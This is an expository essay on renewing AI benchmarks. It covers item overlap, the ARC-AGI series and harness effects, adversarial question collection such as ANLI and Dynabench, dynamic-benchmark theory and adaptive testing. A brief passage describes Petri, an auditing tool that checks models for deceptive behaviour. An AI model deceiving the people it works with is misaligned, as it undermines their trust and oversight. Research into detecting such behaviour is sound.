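Suppose a live test has 200 items. In March, model A gets 60 percent. By June the organisers have replaced 150 of the items, and model B gets 54 percent. B's overall score is lower, but B did better on the 50 items that appear in both tests, getting 36 right (72 percent) to A's 30 (60 percent). B got only 72 of the 150 new items right (48 percent), so the new items must be harder.

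We can estimate what A would have scored in June by assuming that both models' odds of success are multiplied by the same factor when moving from the common items to the new ones. B's odds fell from 72:28 (2.57) to 48:52 (0.92), a factor of about 0.36. A's odds on the common items were 60:40 (1.5), so its odds on the new items would be about 0.54, or a success rate of 35 percent. Over all 200 June items, A would have scored about 41 percent, well below B's 54.

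Fifty common items are too few to be sure of this. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the 12-point difference on those items has a standard error of about 9 points, and getting it down to 3 would take about 490 common items. (The true figure is usually a little smaller, because both models tend to find the same items hard.)

The common items have also been public since March. If B got six of them right only because their answers were in its training data, its success rate on the common items would otherwise have been 60 percent, the same as A's. The items that make the months comparable are thus the ones most likely to have leaked. Replacing a sixth of a test at a time allows a good comparison between one month and the next but leaves most of the test exposed, while replacing everything removes the common items needed for that comparison.

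Organisers can instead rerun model A on the June items, if its developer still offers it. ForecastBench now estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores, which lets it compare models that answered different questions. This requires enough overlap in models or questions to estimate the difficulty well.

### The ARC-AGI series

Test makers can also renew a test by replacing its whole design once models have mastered it. This has happened twice to ARC, a collection of grid puzzles. Chollet had people write the original puzzles by hand because anyone can practise on puzzles that a program generates. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series and calls the original ARC-AGI-1.

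That version lasted about five years. In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Later that year, Chollet announced in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

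ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules that combine several steps or give shapes a meaning the solver must work out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the average time a person needs as about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. In early December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 percent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent.

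ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player must work out even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games, and coming up with ideas was often harder than programming. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable objects, and each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games in the set, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check uses program length, which is also the basis of Kolmogorov complexity.

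### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 means

The score measures how few moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, the model earns roughly

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels have more weight. The software stops a model once it has used about five times the baseline, so any level it does finish is worth at least 4 percent or so.

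When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100 percent and frontier AI 0.26 percent. These figures are less comparable than they look. The 100 percent means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. The scoring baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, which excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

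In *momom2's Shortform*, forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", because the scoring rule guarantees a high human score and penalizes anything below it. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison, but squaring doesn't fully explain the low AI scores at launch. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, scored 0.5 percent. If a finished level earns at least 4 percent of its full credit, the model can't have finished more than about an eighth of the levels by weight.

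### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent in November.

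However, part of this rise comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

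OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

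It now reports both kinds of result. The "standard" harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
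|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than it did with the maximum amount under the standard harness. The low-effort score of 17.5 percent is odd, since the model scored twice as high with no private reasoning. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness preserves.

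Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the jump from 7.8 to 99.9 percent, which circulated widely when GPT-6 came out, compares two different set-ups. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain for two models released two months apart.

The software used to run a model can change which model ranks first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent with its adapter but 70.3 percent under the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. Fable's listed score is 97.7 percent, presumably with its own adapter, so GPT-6.2 would lead when both models use adapters.

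The adapter results seem the better guide to what these systems can do in use, since their developers train them to keep their reasoning and sell them that way. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness measures something narrower, which is how models compare under identical conditions. Those conditions were part of the test's design from the start, and adding new games would not have revealed how much they mattered.

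These adapters handle memory in a general way, unlike harnesses written for particular games. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper therefore treats handcrafted harnesses as a poor measure of general ability.

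### Does success on one version carry over to the next?

The series offers a direct test of whether mastering one design helps with another, because many models have taken several versions. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
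| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Nineteen entries in the full list have scores on both of the later versions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89. The ARC-AGI-2 scores therefore put the models in roughly the right order for a very different test. This is more evidence that a narrow test can predict performance beyond its own format, though here too the models differ widely in ability.

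The scores themselves are much harder to predict. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same score on the first version and are 2 points apart on the second, well within the margin of error for 120 puzzles, but they are 70 points apart on the third. All entries below 80 percent on ARC-AGI-2 score about 10 percent or less on ARC-AGI-3, and all those above 93 percent score at least 96 percent. Entries between 80 and 93 percent on ARC-AGI-2 score anywhere from 2.55 to 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

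Some of that spread is due to the harness software, and the list doesn't state which harness produced each score. But models can differ widely even under the same harness. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent under the standard one, while Gemini 4 Argon, by Faisal's account, scored 49.8 percent. Gemini scored 42 points higher even though it had done slightly worse than GPT-5.6 on the previous design, ARC-AGI-2.

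Another part of the explanation may be that the games require abilities the grid puzzles never tested. A puzzle presents all its evidence at once, whereas in a game the player has to decide what to try, remember what happened and guess what counts as winning. One wrong idea about the goal can waste hundreds of moves. A model could be very good at inferring rules from examples but poor at these other tasks.

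The scoring rule exaggerates such weaknesses. Under the launch rules, a model that finished 60 percent of the levels by weight, using nearly all its permitted moves each time, would score about 2.5 percent. Inkling 2 Small's total score therefore doesn't show whether it failed almost everywhere or made slow progress through many games.

### Training on similar puzzles

A less flattering explanation is that developers had years to train models on puzzles like those in the first two versions, but less than a year for the third. The foundation believes that something like this has happened. Its official scores come from private puzzles, so models can't memorise the answers, but these puzzles resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, the training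 data could cover the format so thoroughly that a model rarely has to adapt much to solve a private one.

The published evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents its grids to models as arrays of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. But the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colour code for ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but they can't tell whether this was deliberate.

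They also acknowledge that they "cannot precisely quantify" how much it helped. The fragment shows exposure to the format, but not how much that exposure affected scores. Researchers have been publishing ARC puzzles, programs and discussions since 2019, so a model could learn the colours from ordinary web text, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help it find the rule. Measuring the effect on scores would require training similar models with and without ARC-style puzzles and comparing them on the private set.

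ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make this kind of preparation less useful. Its 110 private games are harder than its 25 public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. The foundation excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that gets 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the private ones, which is consistent with the intended difference in difficulty.

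This makes the test harder to prepare for but also harder to judge from outside, because we have to rely on the foundation's account of how varied the private games are. Developers can still train on games of the same kind, a danger that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "domain-specific overfitting".

Nobody outside the companies knows how many practice games the leading models used, so it is unclear whether such practice put them at the top. Astra's behaviour suggests that it learns the games as it plays. It writes compact notes about objects and rules in a shorthand it makes up for the game. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. A model could also have acquired these habits by training on thousands of similar games, though such training alone would not explain why the same models also lead on the older puzzles.

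Smaller systems can now do well on both versions too, with enough engineering. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system, built around an open Chinese model, that scored 87.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on public leaderboards with limited hardware. It runs without internet access and was not trained on the test games. Several agents write and test programs for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while an agent playing the ARC-AGI-3 games keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. Both versions use the same model and much of the same software, but Frieder had to design a separate procedure for each, so a person did some of the adapting between test designs.

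### Replacing the design when models master it

The clearest evidence about transfer comes when a new test design is first released, before anyone can train for it. In March 2026 the best existing models all scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that whatever they had learned from grid puzzles did not prepare them for these games under the official conditions. New puzzles in the old ARC-AGI-2 format could not have shown this, because they would have tested the same kind of inference again.

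But a low first score is partly a result of how the tasks are chosen. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a format that models handled well would have been a poor candidate for the next version. The launch score therefore doesn't measure how models do on new kinds of task in general. Inkling 2 Small's scores of 81.7 percent on the earlier version and 2.55 percent on the later one also can't be meaningfully compared, since the two versions have no items in common and are scored on different things.

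Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. It took about five years for a model to approach 90 percent on the first version, less than sixteen months on the second, and just over five months on the third, at least with a provider adapter. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on inventing new ideas.

In a December 2024 remark that Chollet and colleagues repeat, Chollet proposed a stopping point for this process. He wrote that general AI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion answers the openness objection better than any single version of the test does, because it relies on people who keep searching for such tasks and are free to change the format.

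The result still depends on which kinds of tasks the designers consider. All three versions use coloured grids, avoid language and include only tasks with a definite solution that untrained people can find within minutes. ARC Prize itself describes the games as tightly bounded and unlike the open-ended real world. If the designers eventually run out of tasks that AI can't do, it may be because no such tasks are left, or because the remaining ones, such as running a school or settling a dispute, can't be represented on a grid.

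## Items written by people to make a model fail

The designers of the ARC-AGI series look for whole formats that are easy for people and hard for models. Adversarial collection does the same with single questions, which people write to defeat a particular model. The choice of that model strongly influences what ends up in the test, so the relocation claim may still apply even though nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of question to include.

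### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) organised this kind of search into rounds. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model must decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage.

Writers hired online each received a passage and one of the three labels. They had to write a statement for which that label was correct but the model chose another. After each attempt, they saw the model's probability for each label. They had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and they earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

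One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement follows from the story, but the model answered "neither".

Two other people checked every statement that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. Nie and colleagues discarded statements that were still disputed. They then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round against it. The first target was BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and the later targets were groups of RoBERTa models, Facebook's stronger successor to BERT.

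| Round | Test items | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Average attempts | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

The error rates are percentages of all the statements people wrote. The slight rise in the third round probably comes from new sources, such as fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9 percent.

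Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public website for collecting items this way. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. By the time of the paper, people had contributed about 268,000 examples. Between 33 and 44 percent of the examples for each task were confirmed to have caused a model error.

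Facebook later handed the site to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. MLCommons reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. It later merged the project with DataPerf, a series of challenges about improving datasets. The aims listed in MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* include finding a sustainable way to fund the research. The original target models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the problems researchers found with the method apply to any test built this way.

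### Scores on items selected against one model

Before the first round, BERT and RoBERTa had fairly similar scores on ordinary inference tests. BERT got 91.3 percent on one and 86.7 percent on another, while RoBERTa got 92.6 and 90.8 percent. On the first-round test, BERT necessarily scored zero because the test contained only statements it had got wrong, while RoBERTa scored 47.6 percent.

In the second round, the writers worked against RoBERTa. After both models had trained on the first round's data, BERT scored 32.6 percent on the second-round test and RoBERTa 19.3 percent, although RoBERTa was still well ahead on ordinary tests. BERT did no better than guessing, which gives 33 percent, but the test was so heavily weighted towards RoBERTa's mistakes that guessing was enough to win. (RoBERTa scored above zero because each writer faced a randomly chosen member of a group of models, and the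 members' mistakes differed.)

Suppose a test contains only questions that model A gets wrong. Another model, B, will then score

1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong).

Suppose A gets 10 percent of ordinary questions wrong and B gets 20 percent wrong. If their mistakes are independent, A will score zero on this test and B will score 80 percent, although A is the better model. If B makes every mistake A makes, both will score zero. B's score therefore depends on both its ability and how closely its mistakes resemble A's.

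Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that testing models on items written to make one particular model fail rewards developers for making models that are different from that model without being better. For example, a developer could avoid the text that the target model learned from, so that the new model makes other mistakes, which the test's questions wouldn't reveal.

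They also object that adversarial selection removes questions that test skills the target model has already mastered. If that model is good at negation, few questions about negation will get into the test, and a later model's weakness at it may go unnoticed. In their view, failure by current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a question to be useful.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with an automatic filter. The filter trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions in an existing dataset, then removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. Phang and colleagues applied the filter to four datasets, using 18 models as targets.

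Filtering with a stronger target model generally left harder questions. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest target. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of target, and a model usually did especially badly when the target was built on the same base model. Some of this change was noise, because the models' scores after filtering were all between about 35 and 45 percent and a few answers could change their order.

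Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that relying too heavily on one target model is risky. They suggest using several models of different designs, keeping the tests from earlier rounds and adding ordinary questions. These precautions are sensible, but they can't guarantee that the questions will suit future models, as Kiela and colleagues concede.

### Why wrong answers accumulate

Another problem is that when the model disagrees with the writer, the model isn't always wrong. Over all three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5 percent of statements, but other people confirmed model errors on only 9.5 percent, or about half of the disagreements.

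Keeping only the questions a model appears to fail will predictably raise the share that have wrong stored answers. Suppose people write 1,000 questions and 30 of them have the wrong stored answer. A model that answers 95 percent of questions correctly will get about 49 of the other 970 wrong. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 30 faulty questions, because its answers won't match the stored ones. If the organisers keep every question marked wrong, nearly 40 percent of the test will be faulty, compared with 3 percent of the original questions.

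Checking removes many of these questions, but people can also reasonably disagree about an answer. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether eating a burrito counts as eating a sandwich. Most Americans would probably say no, but some regulators have said yes. Phang and colleagues found that their filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most disputed answers.

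### How a target model changes what people write

Adversarial writers also ask different kinds of question. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed three groups of online workers the same Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions about each. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. In all, 741 people wrote questions, and those facing a model could double their pay by fooling it every time.

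Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 in a set of 1,130 ordinary questions to 50 in a set of the same size that fooled BERT, and questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers learned to avoid them. They seem to have turned to arithmetic instead. Kaushik and colleagues classified 100 questions from each group and found arithmetic in 7 of the ordinary ones and 18 of those written to fool BERT, including failed attempts.

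In the earlier notation, the writers changed D(x), the probability of each question. Dates came to matter less and arithmetic more because of one model's strengths and weaknesses, not because the organisers had decided they should. The questions written against ELECTRA showed no similar increase in arithmetic.

The experiment mainly tested whether adversarial questions make better training data. RoBERTa models trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 6 to 10 points higher on three earlier adversarial tests than RoBERTa models trained on the same number of ordinary questions. But training on ordinary questions usually gave better results on 12 other datasets, and for BERT the advantage was significant on nine of them. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT got 35.1 percent exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5 percent after training on the questions that had fooled it.

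These training results also affect how test scores should be interpreted. If training on adversarial questions raises scores on similar questions and often lowers them elsewhere, a higher adversarial score is weak evidence that a model has improved in general.

Kiela and colleagues argued that data should be collected over many rounds, with the model improving each time. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tried 20 rounds, using only ten passages to keep the work affordable. Workers wrote 11,000 statements about these passages to fool a model that improved after each round, 11,000 to fool a model that stayed the same, and 11,000 without a model.

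The researchers and other specialists wrote a separate test about the same passages without using a model. For the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary data were the most accurate. By the end, a model trained on items written against the improving model made 26 percent fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent, which implies about 79 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2 percent. The items written against the model also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8 percent with them and 83.1 percent with ordinary data.

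A long search for statements that fool a model can produce training data that is useful beyond that model. The statements were also more varied and had more complex grammar than ordinary ones. But Wallace and colleagues found no advantage on two outside datasets. After the 20 rounds, the models were better at inference from these ten passages, but the experiment provides little evidence that they improved at inference in general.

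### A theory of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether more rounds of this kind must keep producing better models. Their theory assumes that there is a fixed distribution, D, of all the instances that matter, and that some model could label every one of them correctly. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a model, hₜ, to the current data, Dₜ, with an error rate of at most ε.
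2. People find the model's mistakes. The theory assumes an ideal search that returns them in the proportions in which they occur in D. Call this distribution of mistakes D̄ₜ.
3. The organisers mix the starting data, D₀, in equal parts with the mistakes of every model so far:

Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, D̄₀, D̄₁, …, D̄ₜ).

At the end, all the models vote on each answer. If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for perfect accuracy. Each new model correctly answers every instance that an earlier model got wrong. This means no two models are wrong about the same instance, so the majority is always correct.

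With a positive ε, the models' mistakes can overlap. To see how much, suppose that the starting data follow D exactly. The first model is then wrong on at most ε of D. The second model's data are half original instances and half the first model's mistakes. If it is wrong on at most ε of the whole, it can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half. The same reasoning gives 3ε for the third model, whose data have three parts. The majority is wrong only when at least two models are wrong together, which has a probability of at most

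(ε × 2ε) + (ε × 3ε) + (2ε × 3ε) = 11ε².

This is the guarantee of order ε² after three rounds. If ε is 0.01, the error after voting is at most 0.11 percent, compared with 1 percent for the first model. But if ε is 0.1, the bound is 11 percent, worse than the initial 10 percent. The vote may still do much better, but the theorem guarantees an improvement only when ε is below 1/11.

Shirali and colleagues then prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 no matter how many further rounds there are. When ε is 0.1, this is an error on one instance in 800.

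This can happen, for example, when there are 800 equally likely questions and each of the first twenty models gets 20 of them wrong. For each model, 19 of these are questions only it gets wrong, and the other is a question all twenty models get wrong. People find the shared question in every round, but it is only one in twenty of the mistakes they report, so it never makes up more than 5 percent of the data. A model allowed a 10 percent error rate can therefore keep getting it wrong.

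After the twentieth round, models can start repeating earlier models' mistakes, because each old set of mistakes is now a small part of the data. Shirali and colleagues compare this to forgetting. Voting also can't correct the question that every model gets wrong. The theorem shows that progress can stall in this way, but it doesn't show that it always will.

They also describe a more complicated process that can do better. It runs three rounds and combines the resulting models by a vote. People then look for the combined model's mistakes, which go into the data for another three rounds. This repeats once more, and a final vote combines the three groups of models. The error is at most 543ε³, but it can remain at ε³/2.

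| Permitted error in each round (ε) | Three rounds: upper bound | Any number of rounds: error can remain at | Three groups of three: upper bound | Three groups of three: error can remain at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54.3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.00125% | 0.0543% | 0.00005% |

The ε³ guarantee is therefore useless at a 10 percent error rate. It is better than the ε² guarantee only when ε is below about 2 percent, and it requires nine models and a strict order of work.

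The models in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues were still improving after three rounds, but this doesn't contradict the theory. The theorem shows that progress can stop once the error rate is down to ε²/8. The best model in the experiment was wrong on 15.6 percent of the test, and even if ε were that high, ε²/8 would be only 0.3 percent.

Another theorem covers data with unreliable labels. Suppose 10 percent of instances have random labels, with two possible answers, and a model's error is at most 1 percentage point above the unavoidable minimum. The model will get half of the randomly labeled instances wrong, which is 5 percent of all instances, and will make genuine mistakes on at most another 1 percent. At least five sixths of the reported failures will then be noise. Mixing these failures equally with the original data raises the share of noise from 10 percent to at least about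 47 percent in the next dataset. Shirali and colleagues show that noise can remain a large share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε.

They also simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on SNLI, a set of inference questions. They kept only the instances that one trained model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In each round, the simulation gave more weight to the instances that the latest model got wrong. The error never reached zero in 100 runs on the photographs or 50 runs on the inference questions, even after twenty or more rounds. Runs that did well early tended to stay ahead.

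Runs that resembled the example of the shared question also tended to end with more errors, with correlations of 0.46 for the photographs and 0.68 for the inference questions. This suggests that the example is relevant beyond the mathematics. But the simulations used very small networks and no human writers, so we can't infer from them when people searching for a large language model's mistakes would stall.

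The theory also addresses a different question from ours. It is about whether adversarial rounds produce better models, not what a score on adversarial questions means. It assumes a fixed D that contains everything of interest, which contradicts the openness objection. Under that assumption, people can find mistakes only within D, whereas the main attraction of human writers is that they may ask something nobody had thought to include.

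### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

Defenders of adversarial collection have a good reply to many of these criticisms. Kiela and colleagues argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when people depend on a system for something critical. Adversarial collection can also uncover kinds of failure that no test author would have listed, such as mistakes about what rugby crowds believe about geese.

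Searching for failures is also much more efficient than random sampling when failures are rare. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of including a failure. Someone who suspects a particular weakness might find a failure in a few minutes. If a developer claims that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, a single confirmed example refutes the claim.

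But that example is very weak evidence of how often the model fails. The model would score zero on a test made only of its known failures, whether it failed on one request in ten or one in a million. The fresh-sample guarantees for generators don't apply, because the questions aren't a random sample of what people normally ask.

The share of attempts that fool a model depends on the writers as well as the model, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in normal use. In *Adversarial NLI*, the share of attempts confirmed to have fooled the model fell from 18.3 to 8.1 percent between the first two rounds. Nie and colleagues note that such figures measure a model's quality only if the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. On Dynabench, the error rate was highest for hate speech, at 43.9 percent. Trained analysts wrote those examples, and their skill may explain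 part of the difference from the other tasks.

Bowman and Dahl suggest supplementing ordinary tests with occasional competitions in which people try to find failures in several systems, and comparing how difficult this is for each one. The competitions would avoid selecting all the questions against one model. The result would still depend on who took part, but every system would face the same people.

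We can also use a search to decide what to sample. Suppose a writer discovers that a model often misunderstands a certain kind of sentence. Someone can then collect or generate a new set of such sentences and measure the failure rate, f. If these sentences appear in a share w of ordinary requests, they contribute

w × f

to the model's overall failure rate. For instance, if the model gets 40 percent of them wrong and they appear in one request in 2,000, they cause failures in 0.02 percent of requests. Adding up the contributions of every known weakness gives a minimum for the overall rate, provided that no request is counted twice. It doesn't give a maximum, because there may be weaknesses that nobody has found.

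To sort failures into kinds, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled questions from all three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* by hand according to the inferences they involve, then compared how well different models handled each kind. Their results describe questions written to make a model fail, so estimating how often models fail in ordinary use would require new samples from that use.

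### What limits the search today

More recent projects use experts or language models to find questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, asked specialists for difficult academic questions. Software put each question to several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review, and the final test has 2,500.

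FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, later compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research and estimated that 29 percent conflicted with it. The exam's organisers reviewed a similar group of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. Both estimates fit the pattern described above, in which choosing questions that models fail also favours questions with doubtful answers. Checking answers becomes harder as models improve, because fewer people know enough to tell a model's mistake from the question writer's.

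Language models can search for failures much faster than people. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model talks to the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any software the tested model tries to use. Another model then reads the conversations and looks for behaviour such as deception. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 written scenarios.

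The searching model can generate new messages within a scenario, so the possible conversations are practically unlimited. But people chose the scenarios and the kinds of behaviour to look for. If the searching model never generates a certain request, or the judging model doesn't flag a bad response, the failure won't appear in the results. A searching model that resembles the model it tests may have some of the same blind spots.

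People have different blind spots, but they also work within limits that someone else has set. The writers for *Adversarial NLI* could use any facts, words or tricks they liked, but each of their more than 160,000 examples had to be an English statement about a short passage, with three possible answers.

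## Choosing items to suit the model being tested

Adversarial writers look for new questions that a particular model gets wrong. An adaptive test also fits its questions to the model, but it takes them from an existing bank and favours those that the model has a roughly even chance of getting right.

Examiners first used adaptive tests on people. The licensing exam for American nurses has matched its questions to each candidate's ability since 1994. Candidates of very different ability can all get about half their answers right, because the stronger ones get harder questions. The percentage of right answers is therefore a poor way to compare them, and examiners need a score that accounts for how hard each person's questions were.

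### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed from the 1950s onwards, provides such a score. Most adaptive tests of language models use a version called the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. On an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 succeeds half the time and a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 82 percent of the time. If a were 0.5, the second model would succeed 62 percent of the time, so the item would separate the two models less well.

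Researchers get these values by calibration. They give the items to many models and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the answers. (C-test ONE measures difficulty in bits without using the tested models' answers.) They usually set the scale so that the calibration models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from whichever items it takes.

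We learn very little from a question that a model is almost certain to get right. Fisher information puts a number on this:

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability. Because a is squared, doubling an item's discrimination can make it four times as informative. Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The usual adaptive test picks the remaining item with the most information at the current ability estimate.

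### A test with four items

Suppose a bank has four items. Before the test, we assume the model's ability comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so our first estimate is 0. The last three columns give each item's information at the start, after one answer and after two.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Start (θ = 0) | After one answer (θ = 0.49) | After two (θ = 0.25) |
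|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | used | used |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 | used |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test starts with B, and the model gets it right. The new estimate is the most probable ability given the answers so far, which is the solution of

θ = Σ a(x − P),

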